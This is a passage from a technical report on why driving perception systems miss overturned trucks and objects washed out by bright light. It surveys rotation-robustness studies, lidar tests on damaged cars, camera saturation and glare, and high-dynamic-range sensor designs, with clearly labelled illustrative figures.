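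Abbas and Deny's experiment is more useful for judging the effect of rotation alone. They used 3D models of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a garbage truck, a jeep and a tractor. A standard classifier recognised each model more than 90% of the time when it was nearly upright. They rotated each object around one axis at a time, against two ordinary backgrounds and a grey one, to produce 27,540 images of unusual poses.

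All 38 networks did worse on the rotated images than on the upright ones, with accuracy dropping by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. That is much less than 97%, mainly because the objects stayed at a suitable size and were rotated around only one axis, and because many of the networks were better.

The networks did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees out of the image plane, so that the camera recorded a different side of it. This is a problem for driving because vehicles that tip over often come to rest at a roll of about 90 degrees. The best network, an EfficientNet that Google had trained on 300 million images, recognised a forklift in every orientation but mistook a tank at 90 degrees for a shield.

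Rotating the object around all three axes lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points, and varying its size as well brought even the best network down to 75%. Multiplying the chance of classifying the rotated object correctly by the chance of classifying the resized one correctly predicted most of these results. If a detector finds 80% of overturned trucks at close range and 70% of upright trucks at a long distance, the predicted rate for overturned trucks at that distance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, a drop that testing pose only at close range would not reveal.

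A network may not be able to combine a category and a viewpoint that appeared only separately in its training data. For example, the data may include upright trucks and cars lying on their sides, but no trucks lying on their sides. AlexNet's poor result on new objects is discouraging. Abbas and Deny also cite Madan and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging small changes in pose and found that these made ResNet18 and CLIP fail. A direct test would keep some combinations of category and viewpoint out of the training data. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a split of this kind for vehicle detection. The real training images show vehicles within 20 degrees of one line, facing either way along it, and the test images show them within 20 degrees of a right angle to it.

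### People and vision-language models

People recognize objects in unusual poses much better than vision classifiers do, provided they have enough time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 147 images of 51 objects to 24 people, five vision networks and seven *vision-language models*, which process images and text together. Each person or model chose between two names for each object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

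| Viewer | Upright objects, % correct | Rotated objects, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
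| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

People who saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds did about as well as the vision networks but made different mistakes. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as each other. For example, all of them misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas most people judged by the overall shape.

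With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 110 km/h covers 61 metres. But those two seconds included reading two names and pressing a key, and a driver can brake for a large object in the road without knowing what it is.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled an EfficientNet. On the other rotated images, the best vision network got 82% right, and people still got nearly all of them right. The test also differed from detection on the road because the objects had no background and each image came with two possible names, one of which was always correct.

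In this test, Gemini recognised rotated objects almost as well as people did. This may be because it compared the image with both names before deciding, or because it had trained on more pictures of this kind. Google hasn't published enough about its training data to tell.

In an earlier example of an actual rollover, from *GPT-4V as Traffic Assistant* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V correctly described a vehicle that had tipped onto its side and was resting in the median. This single case doesn't show how often the model would get such scenes right.

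More recent work has mostly tested whether models can reason about rotation, which is a different skill from recognising a rotated object:

- *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) compares 12 vision-language models. On average they could tell whether an object had rotated between two views 87.8% of the time, but they were poor at estimating the angle.
- *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models can read text in a rotated image, yet almost always fail to predict what an upright image will look like after rotation.
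- *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) presents a model that estimates which way objects face. After a 90-degree rotation of the whole picture, its estimate of the vertical axis was wrong by about 84 degrees. That is close to the error one would expect if the model took the top of the picture to be up.

The second result is mildly encouraging because current models recognised rotated content, although that content was text. The third suggests that the assumption of an upright world persists in at least one recent model. Neither provides a recall figure for overturned trucks, and the models in Ollikka and colleagues' test are now too old to represent current ones. None of these studies tested the smaller, faster networks that run in cars.

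### Detectors made for driving

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) comes closest to a test of the Taiwan crash. The researchers recreated the overturned truck in a driving simulator and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with a camera, a lidar and a radar. The truck was one of ten scenarios, which they ran at different times of day and in rain and fog.

The researchers were testing software that compares the sensors' outputs every 0.3 seconds to find which one is wrong. It distinguishes between missing or phantom objects, objects more than 2.5 metres out of place, and objects with the wrong class. About 97% of the time, the best version correctly determined whether each of these faults was present. But this is an average over all ten scenarios, so it doesn't show whether Apollo's camera detector found the truck.

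Apollo's camera software estimates an object's position by fitting a 3D template for the predicted class to the image. If it mistakes the roof of a truck for the side of a van, it may therefore also put the vehicle at the wrong distance.

A separate run with a deer shows that comparing sensors can fail when they miss the same object. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the software raised the alarm. Closer to the car, the deer left the radar's field of view. For a few metres both the camera and the lidar missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped. The same could happen with an overturned truck that is unlike the examples used to train both detectors.

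#### Damaged cars and lidar

A lidar system can still miss an overturned truck. The truck reflects the laser, so lidar measures its shape directly. But a network usually has to find the vehicle among the measured points, and that network was trained on ordinary vehicles.

In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) tested this with damaged cars. They crashed cars in a simulator, recorded them with a virtual lidar, then repaired the cars and recorded them again in the same places. This produced 15,340 scenes. They ran three detectors trained only on KITTI, a set of real recordings from Germany, and measured *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections.

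When ordinary cars were damaged, the score fell from 65.2 to 43.7 for a detector called PointPillars, from 72.7 to 56.7 for SECOND, and from 83.1 to 63.3 for Part-A². The cars and their locations were the same, so the damage must have caused the drop.

Not all of it comes from cars that the detector failed to detect. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes had an overlap of at least 0.7, meaning the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. If a predicted box is exactly the right size for a car 4.6 metres long but sits one metre too far forward, the overlap is 3.6 ÷ 5.6, or 0.64. The car counts as missed, although a self-driving car would probably still brake for it. When Lehner and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 0.5, PointPillars' score for undamaged ordinary cars rose from 65.2 to 98.9.

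PointPillars and SECOND scored lower on undamaged old cars and sports cars than on ordinary cars that had crashed. An unusual car model can evidently be harder to detect than a crashed car, so an investigator should rule out the car model as the cause before blaming pose.

All the cars in this test stood upright on the ground, so the results don't measure recall for overturned vehicles. The boxes have only one orientation angle, which can describe a car that has turned but not one on its side. Lehner and colleagues suggest that Part-A² did best because it concentrates on parts such as wheels. If so, that advantage might shrink for a vehicle whose wheels are in the air or out of sight.

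Other papers also give evidence that lidar detectors depend on viewpoint. *GACE* (2023) shows that SECOND's precision on real traffic varies strongly with which side of the vehicle faces the lidar. *RIDE* (2024) treats poor robustness to rotation as a weakness of existing lidar detectors and proposes a design to fix it.

### Mapping recall over 180 poses

An investigator with access to the detector can measure the effect of pose directly. The method is to render a vehicle in a regular grid of poses and calculate recall for each one:

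1. *Choose the angles.* Twelve yaw values, 30 degrees apart, cover a full turn. Five roll values (0, 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) cover a vehicle that is upright, tipping, on either side or on its roof. Three pitch values (−30, 0 and 30 degrees) add a nose that points down or up, as in a ditch or on a bank. That makes 12 × 5 × 3, or 180 cells.

2. *Apply the rotations in a fixed order.* Alcorn and colleagues applied roll first, then pitch, then yaw. With this order a truck with a roll of 90 degrees and no pitch lies on its side at every yaw. Its lowest point should then touch the road, since a floating truck would be unfamiliar for another reason.

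3. *Hold everything else fixed.* The light, the background, the camera settings and the distance stay the same in all 180 cells. A distance of 100 metres is a sensible start, because that is roughly where a car at 110 km/h needs its first good detection.

4. *Use many vehicles.* With one truck and one image per cell, the result would be a single hit or miss. Twenty truck models, each rendered five times with angles that differ by a few degrees, give 100 images per cell and 18,000 in total. At a recall of 0.5, the margin of error is then about 0.10 either way. In practice it is larger, because five images of the same truck are not independent.

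5. *Save every box, including those below the threshold.* Otherwise weak detections and missing ones look the same.

The table contains invented results for four of the cells, all with a pitch of zero. Recall here counts every box that passes the threshold, whatever its label.

| Pose of the truck | Right label | Wrong label | Box below threshold | No box | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw 0°, roll 0°: upright, rear doors visible | 97 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
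| Yaw 90°, roll 0°: upright across the road, side visible | 91 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Yaw 0°, roll 90°: on its side along the lane, rear doors visible | 63 | 9 | 20 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Yaw 90°, roll 90°: on its side across the road, roof visible | 21 | 14 | 46 | 19 | 0.35 |

The last row corresponds to the truck in Taiwan. It should be compared with the second row, where the truck has the same yaw. Comparing it with the first row would mix the effect of pose with that of size, because on the camera assumed earlier, a 12-metre truck 100 metres away is about 175 pixels wide when it stands across the road but only 37 when its rear faces the camera. Recall falls by 0.59 between the second and last rows, and most of the extra misses are weak boxes, so in this invented case the detector usually responds to the roof, but too weakly.

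The investigator would repeat the grid at shorter distances, such as 60 and 30 metres. If recall for the roof recovers only at 30 metres, the car can slow down but not stop before reaching the vehicle.

For a particular crash, rebuilding the scene is better than relying on the general map. The investigator renders the same type of truck at the same place and in the same light, once as it lay and once upright at the same yaw. If the detector finds the upright truck but misses the overturned one over the whole approach, pose was probably enough to cause the miss. If it misses both, the investigator has to look for another cause, such as exposure or an unusual type of truck. In the two Florida crashes the trailers were upright, so the investigator would compare yaw angles instead.

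All this requires the software version that was in the car. An outsider can run the test on an open-source detector, but the result would be weak evidence about Tesla's detector.

### Why rotating the photograph is a poorer test

It is much easier to make a truck appear to lie on its side by rotating an ordinary photograph 90 degrees, but this also rotates the road, horizon and sky. A camera on an upright car would not produce such a picture, so if the detector fails, the reason may be the sideways road rather than the truck's pose.

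Rotating a picture also cannot reveal a new surface, so a rotated photograph of a truck's rear doors still shows only the rear doors. At best, rotation can imitate the pose in the third row of the table, where the truck lies along the lane, but not the pose in the fourth row, where the roof faces the camera, as it did with the truck in Taiwan.

A detector can also pass this test merely because it was trained on randomly rotated images, which developers often use to make networks more robust. Abbas and Deny found that the EfficientNets trained this way handled rotated images very well but still had trouble when only the object was rotated. The strongest networks they tested generally did better when the background turned with the object than when it stayed upright, while many weaker networks did worse. The test can therefore overstate how safe a strong network is, or understate it for a weak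 one.

### Whether renders can stand in for photographs

In all these experiments, a detector may miss a rendered truck because it is rendered. The first check is to test the detector on upright images of the same truck. If it recognises the truck upright but misses it overturned, the rendering alone cannot explain the miss. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, the five vision networks recognised between 91% and 100% of the rendered objects when they were rotated by no more than 10 degrees.

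The miss could still come from the combination of an unusual pose and an artificial appearance. A detector might recognize an upright truck with slightly artificial paint and a real truck on its side, but miss an overturned truck with artificial paint. Ruling that out requires real photographs of unusual poses and renders that match them.

Alcorn and colleagues compared photographs with matching renders in two tests. The first checked the general quality of the renders using 56 pairs. The researchers had found these photographs online by description, such as a car's make and model, rather than by pose. The classifier's top prediction was the same for both images in 71% of the pairs. For the second test, they collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered the same objects in the same poses. The classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched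 photographs of unusual views.

That number is less impressive than it looks because the researchers selected photographs on which the classifier had failed, and it fails on nearly all renders in random poses anyway. The comparison shows that such failures also occur with real photographs, but not whether the classifier fails more often on renders. To test that, the sample would also have to include photographs of unusual poses that the classifier got right.

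Abbas and Deny also tested real images, using about 10,000 frames from videos people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on a set of ordinary photographs, compared with 29.5 points lower for the rendered poses. Renders may exaggerate the problem, but the videos probably contained far fewer unusual poses, because people who walk around a chair rarely film it from below or turn it over.

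For an overturned truck, a practical approach is to collect as many real photographs as possible, say 60, without first checking whether the detector succeeds on them. The investigator then renders each scene and compares the detector's result on each photograph with its result on the matching render. If the detector misses 30 of the trucks in the photographs and 33 in the renders, and they are mostly the same trucks, the investigator can place some trust in the map of 180 cells. If it misses 10 in the photographs and 40 in the renders, the map mainly measures the effect of rendering.

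### From test poses to the road

The other objection is that random poses are not the poses found on roads. Alcorn and colleagues drew every angle with equal probability, so a bus was as likely to be standing on its nose as on its wheels. The 97% therefore cannot be the rate at which a car fails to recognise vehicles in traffic. To estimate that rate, one has to weight each pose by how often it occurs:

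overall miss rate = sum over all poses of (share of encounters in that pose × miss rate in that pose)

Suppose, for illustration, that one vehicle in 10,000 is lying on its side, and that the detector misses 60% of those and 1% of all others. The overall miss rate is 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.60, or about 1.006%. If the detector missed only 1% of overturned vehicles too, the overall rate would be 1%. The 97% is therefore far too high as a failure rate on the road. But recall for overturned vehicles has to be reported separately, because the overall rate barely changes even when the detector is 60 times as likely to miss them.

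A detector can also miss a vehicle in one frame without causing a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes the case of a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops a car it has been following only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash becomes unavoidable after five more. A detector that missed 80% of frames at random would have about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of missing all 14 frames in any given run.

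Misses caused by pose are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame. As a car approaches an overturned truck in its lane, the truck gets larger in the image but its pose hardly changes. If the detector misses the truck in one frame because of its pose, it will probably miss it in the next one too, so a calculation that treats the frames as independent will underestimate the risk.

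## How bright light erases an object from the image, and how cameras can prevent it

If a camera records a white trailer and the sky behind it as the same white, even a network that recognises trucks in every pose has no outline to detect. Tesla explained the Williston crash in roughly this way.

### How a pixel runs out of room

Light that falls on a pixel frees electrons, which the pixel stores until the end of the exposure. It has room for a limited number, its *full-well capacity*, perhaps 10,000 in a small pixel. Once it is full, extra light adds nothing. The electronics then convert the charge into a number, which has an upper limit of its own. For a 12-bit sensor with a linear response:

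reading = min(4,095, c × luminance × exposure)

"min" means the smaller of the two values. Luminance is the brightness of a surface, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Exposure combines exposure time and gain, and c is a constant that depends on the lens and sensor.

The values below are illustrative. The camera has set its exposure to give the road a pixel value of 737, so c × exposure is 0.737.

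| Surface | Luminance (cd/m²) | Reading if there were no limit | Actual reading | Reading at one third of the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1,000 | 737 | 737 | 246 |
| Side of a white trailer | 9,000 | 6,633 | 4,095 | 2,211 |
| Sky | 12,000 | 8,844 | 4,095 | 2,948 |

At the original exposure, the camera records everything brighter than about 5,560 cd/m² as 4,095, its maximum pixel value. The trailer and the sky are both brighter than that, so the edge between them disappears. At one third of the exposure, their pixel values differ by 737 levels.

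The shorter exposure makes dark areas darker and noisier. The shaded underside of the trailer, at say 20 cd/m², reads 15 at the original exposure and only 5 at the shorter one. The number of electrons a pixel collects, N, varies randomly by about √N, so cutting the light to a third makes the noise about 1.7 times as large relative to the signal.

The sensor's dynamic range sets how much of this trade-off is unavoidable:

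dynamic range (decibels) = 20 × log₁₀(full-well capacity ÷ noise in the dark)

With a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a noise of 2.5 electrons, an ordinary sensor has a dynamic range of 4,000 to 1, or 72 decibels. The sky in the example is 600 times as bright as the underside of the trailer, a ratio of only 56 decibels, so the sensor could have recorded the whole scene. The edge vanished because the exposure was wrong. A wider dynamic range would have made the camera more tolerant of that mistake.

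Some scenes exceed an ordinary sensor's dynamic range. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports that headlamps and street lights can be five orders of magnitude brighter than the dark areas near them. That is a range of 100 decibels, more than a 72-decibel sensor can capture in a single exposure.

### Other faults that look like overexposure

People call many washed-out pictures "overexposed" even though no pixel on the object has reached its maximum value. These pictures may need a different remedy from those with saturated pixels.

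*Stray light* comes from scattering and reflection inside the camera. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how light from one bright point spreads over the sensor with the function

g(r) = p₁δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

where r is the distance from the point in pixels. The first term is the light that lands where it should, and the second is a halo that fades with distance. The four parameters p₁ to p₄ depend on the camera and lens.

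The halo adds the same amount of light to an object and its immediate background, which reduces the contrast between them. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's dark coat collects 20 electrons and one on the road behind collects 60. If a headlamp adds 400 to each, the ratio falls from 3:1 to about 1.1:1. The difference is still 40 electrons, but the noise in the brighter pixel grows from about 8 electrons to 21.

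Even with good lens coatings, reflections inside the lens can be brighter than a dark road. Liu and colleagues note that light reflected between two coated surfaces typically reaches the sensor at less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength. But if the source is 100,000 times as bright as the road beside it, the reflection can still be up to ten times as bright as the road. Alam and colleagues add that the cameras on self-driving cars often have simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings.

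Stray light and saturation also reinforce each other. Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated phone pictures of cyclists in front of headlights. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, the cyclists at first became easier to see, but at the longest exposure the saturated halo from the headlights spread across them.

Pale surfaces can blend together even when no pixel is saturated. If the trailer had a luminance of 11,900 cd/m² instead of 9,000, its pixels would read 2,923 at the shorter exposure, only 25 levels below the sky. Random noise in one pixel at that brightness is about 35 levels, so single pixels can't reliably distinguish the trailer from the sky. Software may still detect a long straight edge by averaging along it.

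*Tone mapping* is the image-processing step that compresses the sensor's values into a narrower range, and how much contrast it removes depends on the encoding. Alam and colleagues compare three ways of encoding the values. Linear encoding keeps them in proportion. Gamma encoding raises each value, as a fraction of the maximum, to a power below 1. Logarithmic encoding uses the logarithm of the reading divided by the logarithm of the maximum. Applied to the shorter exposure in the example, with a gamma of 2.2 and 8-bit output, they give these results:

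| Encoding | Road | Trailer | Sky | Gap between trailer and sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15 | 138 | 184 | 46 |
| Gamma | 71 | 193 | 220 | 27 |
| Logarithmic | 169 | 236 | 245 | 9 |

Gamma and logarithmic encoding make the road lighter but reduce the contrast between bright surfaces. For the paler trailer, gamma leaves a gap of one level. Even so, Alam and colleagues had found logarithmic encoding to be among the best in earlier tests, perhaps because it preserves more detail in the shadows. The right curve depends on how bright the important object is.

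*Slow auto-exposure* can overexpose the image as a car leaves a tunnel. Suppose the tunnel averages 50 cd/m² and the road outside 3,000, so exposure has to fall by a factor of 60. If the control loop can cut it by at most 20% per frame, the camera needs 19 frames to adjust. At 20 frames a second, a car at 110 km/h covers 29 metres in that time.

Auto-exposure can also overexpose an object when its surroundings are dark. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), a study of cameras that measure a driver's heart rate, describes a standard control that aims for an average of mid-grey across the whole frame. Because the dark roof and rear seats filled most of the picture, the camera lengthened the exposure until the driver's face saturated. The same control could overexpose a white truck on dark tarmac.

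*Flashing lights* at night combine several of these effects and change them from frame to frame.

An investigator with a few seconds of raw frames and the exposure settings can usually distinguish between these causes:

| Cause | Sign in the raw frames | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Object and background both at the maximum, with no noise | Look for the edge in a frame with a shorter exposure |
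| Stray light | Dark areas become steadily brighter towards a strong source | Compare dark pixels near the source with others far from it |
| Pale surfaces | Readings below the maximum, nearly equal, with normal noise | Average the pixels along the expected edge |
| Tone mapping | A clear edge that is missing from the processed picture | Process the same raw frame with a different curve |
| Slow auto-exposure | Large saturated areas that shrink over successive frames | Plot exposure time and gain against time |
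| Flashing lights | Brightness and colour near the object rise and fall in a rhythm | Compare that rhythm with the detector's scores |

The investigator needs to check each colour separately, because green pixels often saturate before red and blue ones when a white object is in daylight. Some sensors also merge several exposures before producing output labelled "raw". In that case the investigator needs the separate exposures, because the merged value may not show which of them had saturated.

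### Tests with brightened images and real exposures

Most large tests of detectors under strong light start from ordinary pictures and make them brighter. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports the largest set of results, covering 30 detectors that combine images from several cameras into a map seen from above. It tests them on images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, altered in eight ways and at three levels of severity. The score combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

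On brightened images, the detectors kept between 54% and 96% of their normal score. Detectors that scored higher on normal images did not always score higher on brightened ones. Sparse4D scored 0.544 on normal images and DETR3D scored 0.422, but both scored about 0.40 after brightening. Detectors that explicitly estimated the depth of each pixel tended to lose more of their score on altered images, though many of them also used smaller images. Darkening lowered scores more than brightening did, and one detector kept only 12% of its normal score.

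Adding lidar almost removed the effect. The score of a camera-only version of the BEVFusion detector fell from 0.412 to 0.290 on brightened images, while the score of the version with lidar fell only from 0.714 to 0.702. The test left the lidar data unaltered, which is fair because sunlight that saturates a camera may not disturb lidar as much.

The researchers brightened finished pictures, in which the camera had already recorded the edge of every trailer, so none of this measures overexposure in the sensor. If the adjustment adds a fixed amount to each pixel, it also turns black shadows grey, whereas a longer exposure multiplies the light and leaves deep shadows fairly dark. Brightening a finished picture also adds no halo or sensor noise. The researchers used night and rain scenes to test whether training on their altered images helped with real ones, so the realism of the bright images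 remains largely untested.

Other benchmarks have the same limitation. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) includes strong sunlight among 27 synthetic faults. On a corrupted version of nuScenes, *DepthFusion* (2025), a detector that combines lidar and cameras, lost 4.6 points overall and less than 3 for weather, but an average over several kinds of weather can hide a larger loss in one of them. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) also generated its faulty images in software, but it tested them on a simulated driving system as well as six detectors, which made it possible to see whether a bad image led to bad driving.

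For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), researchers displayed 2,000 images on a monitor and took 202,000 photographs of them with different shutter speeds, apertures, sensitivities and room lighting. The usual digital alterations did not reproduce the changes they observed. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up set that uses printed pictures, six kinds of lighting, and shutter times from a quarter of a second to a thousandth. Both sets test the classification of everyday objects, so they don't measure how often classifiers miss vehicles, but they are a good reason to distrust a safety claim based only on digitally brightened images.

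Alam and colleagues took real exposures of a tunnel scene in a laboratory at a range of exposure times, with bright light sources and again under even lighting. They then ran software for detecting, tracking and classifying objects and for estimating depth. Without any correction, the results became much worse at the highest exposures. However, the researchers treated the detector's own output under even lighting as the correct answer, so an object that it missed in both pictures would not have counted as an error.

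They also tried to remove the glare in software, which can subtract the halo given the halo function and the brightness of the source. When the source has saturated, its true brightness is unknown, so their method estimates it from the amount of stray light in areas that should be black. This improved results across several tasks, but the method needs enough dark areas in the picture and an accurate halo function, and it cannot recover what lay behind a saturated patch.

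Tests still contain few real overexposed traffic scenes. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) analyses 53,091 objects recorded by a camera on a car, but excludes the overexposed frames because there were too few to break down by size, speed and brightness.

### Emergency lights at night

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent experiment with real bright lights, to try to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances or fire engines. They filmed cars with flashing emergency lights through seven driver-assistance cameras, including one from a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four open-source detectors on the videos. They had no access to Tesla's own detector.

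In one test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with its emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but three of the detectors repeatedly fell below 0.4 while they were on. Between two frames of another Tesla video, the SSD detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

The researchers also measured the lamp with a light sensor and found that its brightness rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. The detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate, which is strong evidence that the flashing caused the changes. The effect also depended on the type of light. The Faster R-CNN detector gave the car a score below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with red and blue lights, but above 0.9 in roughly 90% of frames with blue lights alone.

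Three standard tracking programs did not make up for the lost detections. The Tesla camera records 36 frames a second, so half a flash cycle lasts about 14 frames. If the score stayed low for that long, a tracker that drops an object after nine missed frames would lose the car on every flash.

Daylight greatly reduced the effect. The team filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away as the light faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. This supports flashing lights as an explanation for crashes at night, but not for a crash involving a white truck in the morning sun.

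The cars in these tests were parked and close by, and the detectors were trained on general photographs instead of a manufacturer's driving data, so the score drops may be larger or smaller in a real system. The videos had also gone through each camera's image processing, so they do not show how much of the drop came from saturation, stray light, or the camera adjusting its exposure.

Existing lens-flare removal software made images look better but did not improve detection much, and it was too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues built an alternative that cleans the image, runs a detector retrained on artificial emergency lights, and combines its output with the original detector's. In tests on real YouTube videos, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33 for two of the detectors, while processing 30 to 50 frames a second. Such gains would keep many weak detections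 from being missed, provided that confidence in false detections does not rise too.

### Recording several brightness ranges

A camera can reduce saturation by combining a long and a short exposure. In the trailer example, the long exposure supplies the road, and the short one supplies the trailer and sky. Photographers measure the difference between exposures in *stops*, each of which doubles the light. *UltraFusion* (2025) puts the normal limit for merging at 3 to 4 stops, a factor of 8 to 16, because larger differences often cause alignment or brightness errors in the merged picture.

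*UltraFusion* extends the limit to 9 stops, a factor of 512. It uses a generative model to fill in missing highlights, with the darker picture as a guide. The resulting photographs are attractive, but a driving system needs to distinguish edges that were in the scene from edges the model generated.

Exposures taken one after another also record moving objects in different places. If a car crosses the road 20 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, and two exposures start 10 milliseconds apart, the car moves 15 centimetres between them. On the camera assumed earlier, that is about 11 pixels, enough to give the car a double edge. *Real-time Tone Mapping* (2020) lists this distortion as a drawback of sensors with several exposure times, along with sudden changes in noise where the picture switches from one exposure to another. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) treats the time gap as a security weakness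 that an attacker could exploit with pulsed light.

*Split-pixel* sensors avoid most of the delay by putting a large and a small light detector in each pixel. Liu and colleagues simulated a design in which the small detector is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. The sensor reads the large detector twice, with high and low gain, and the small one once. Software averages the two large-detector readings where both are valid, uses the low-gain reading where the high-gain one has saturated, and uses the small detector's reading where both have saturated.

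In the trailer example, the large detector reads 4,095 for both the trailer and the sky, but the small one reads 66 for the trailer and 88 for the sky. Multiplying these readings by 100 gives 6,600 and 8,800, close to what the large detector would have read without its limit. The factor of 100 can add as much as 40 decibels of dynamic range.

The recovered part of the image has coarser brightness levels. One step of the small detector corresponds to 100 steps of the large one, so the paler trailer at 11,900 cd/m² would be recorded as 88, the same as the sky. The small detector also collects few electrons, about 162 from the original trailer and 216 from the sky, with random noise of about 13 and 15 electrons respectively. The boundary between the original trailer and the sky is still present, but with far more noise than in an ordinary well-exposed part of the image.

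Liu and colleagues tested the design on their 2,000 simulated scenes. Average detection performance for cars was 0.39 with both the standard and the split-pixel sensor, and for people it rose only from 0.224 to 0.244. But in a tunnel scene and in one with strong headlight glare, the split-pixel image clearly preserved details that the standard one lost. Most of the scenes presumably contained few objects that the standard sensor had washed out, so the average is a poor measure of how much the design helps with overexposed objects. All the scenes were static, so the test could not reveal problems with motion.

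Such sensors are harder to make, and the extra detectors take up space. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) notes that an older sensor with two pixel sizes never dominated the market because its resolution was poor and it was complicated to manufacture. The paper proposes arranging large and small pixels irregularly to keep more detail.

High-dynamic-range sensors are nevertheless available for cars. *Lights, Camera, Attack* cites the product brief of an 8.3-megapixel automotive sensor with a claimed range of 140 decibels, or 10 million to 1. Storing that range in equal steps takes 24 bits. If tone mapping then compresses those 24 bits into 8, it discards far more information than in the 12-bit example, so detail that a better sensor captures can still be lost.

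A *modulo* sensor restarts a pixel from zero when it reaches its limit, like the odometer of an old car. With a restart every 4,096 steps, the trailer's 6,633 would become 2,537 and the sky's 8,844 would become 652. Software then has to work out how many times each pixel restarted, and a wrong count could create a false edge. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report that the YOLOv10 detector did about as well on images recovered this way as on high-dynamic-range ones, and much better than on saturated images. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) tests the idea with simulated saturation on KITTI's driving pictures. Those pictures came from an ordinary camera, so they cannot contain the full range of light that a modulo sensor would face.

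### Setting the exposure for the detector

An ordinary sensor may be good enough if the camera sets the right exposure. Standard auto-exposure targets a pleasant average brightness, which may not suit a detector. In 2021 Onzon, Mannan and Heide proposed training the exposure control together with the detector. A network sets the exposure, the detector processes the resulting image, and training uses the detector's errors to adjust both. The 2026 review *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* lists their work with several later approaches, including one from 2024 that learns exposure control by trial and error.

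In dim scenes, the 2021 method reduces noise by lengthening the exposure and lowering the gain, but the longer exposure blurs anything that moves. The crossing car described above would smear over 11 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure. *JOCA* (2025) accounts for this blur, so it shortens the exposure and raises the gain. It also optimises the camera hardware, and the resulting designs tend to have larger pixels, which collect more light, but fewer of them fit on a sensor of the same size. These findings mainly concern dim scenes and do not show that the method would keep a sunlit trailer visible.

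A well-chosen simple exposure rule may capture much of the benefit in ordinary scenes. In a simulation for *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), average car detection was about the same with the best fixed exposure, a rule that favoured the centre of the picture, and several merged exposures. But the scenes typically had a brightness range of only about 500 to 1, or 54 decibels, which a single exposure can cover. According to the study, merged exposures should help in certain cases.

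A camera that uses one exposure for the whole frame has to compromise between a dark tunnel and the bright road beyond it. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) proposes a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 4,800 exposure times for a picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels. The blocks on the trailer could have a short exposure while those on the road had a long one. This method needs specialised circuits. It was designed to make better pictures, and nobody seems to have shown yet that it helps a detector on the road.

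Learned control also still depends on what the camera recorded a moment earlier, so a truck that comes into view just as the car leaves a tunnel may saturate before the control has any information about it.

### Giving the network raw data

If processing removes an edge that the sensor recorded, the obvious remedy is to give the detector the raw data. The paler trailer, for example, differed from the sky by 25 levels in the raw frame but by only one after gamma encoding.

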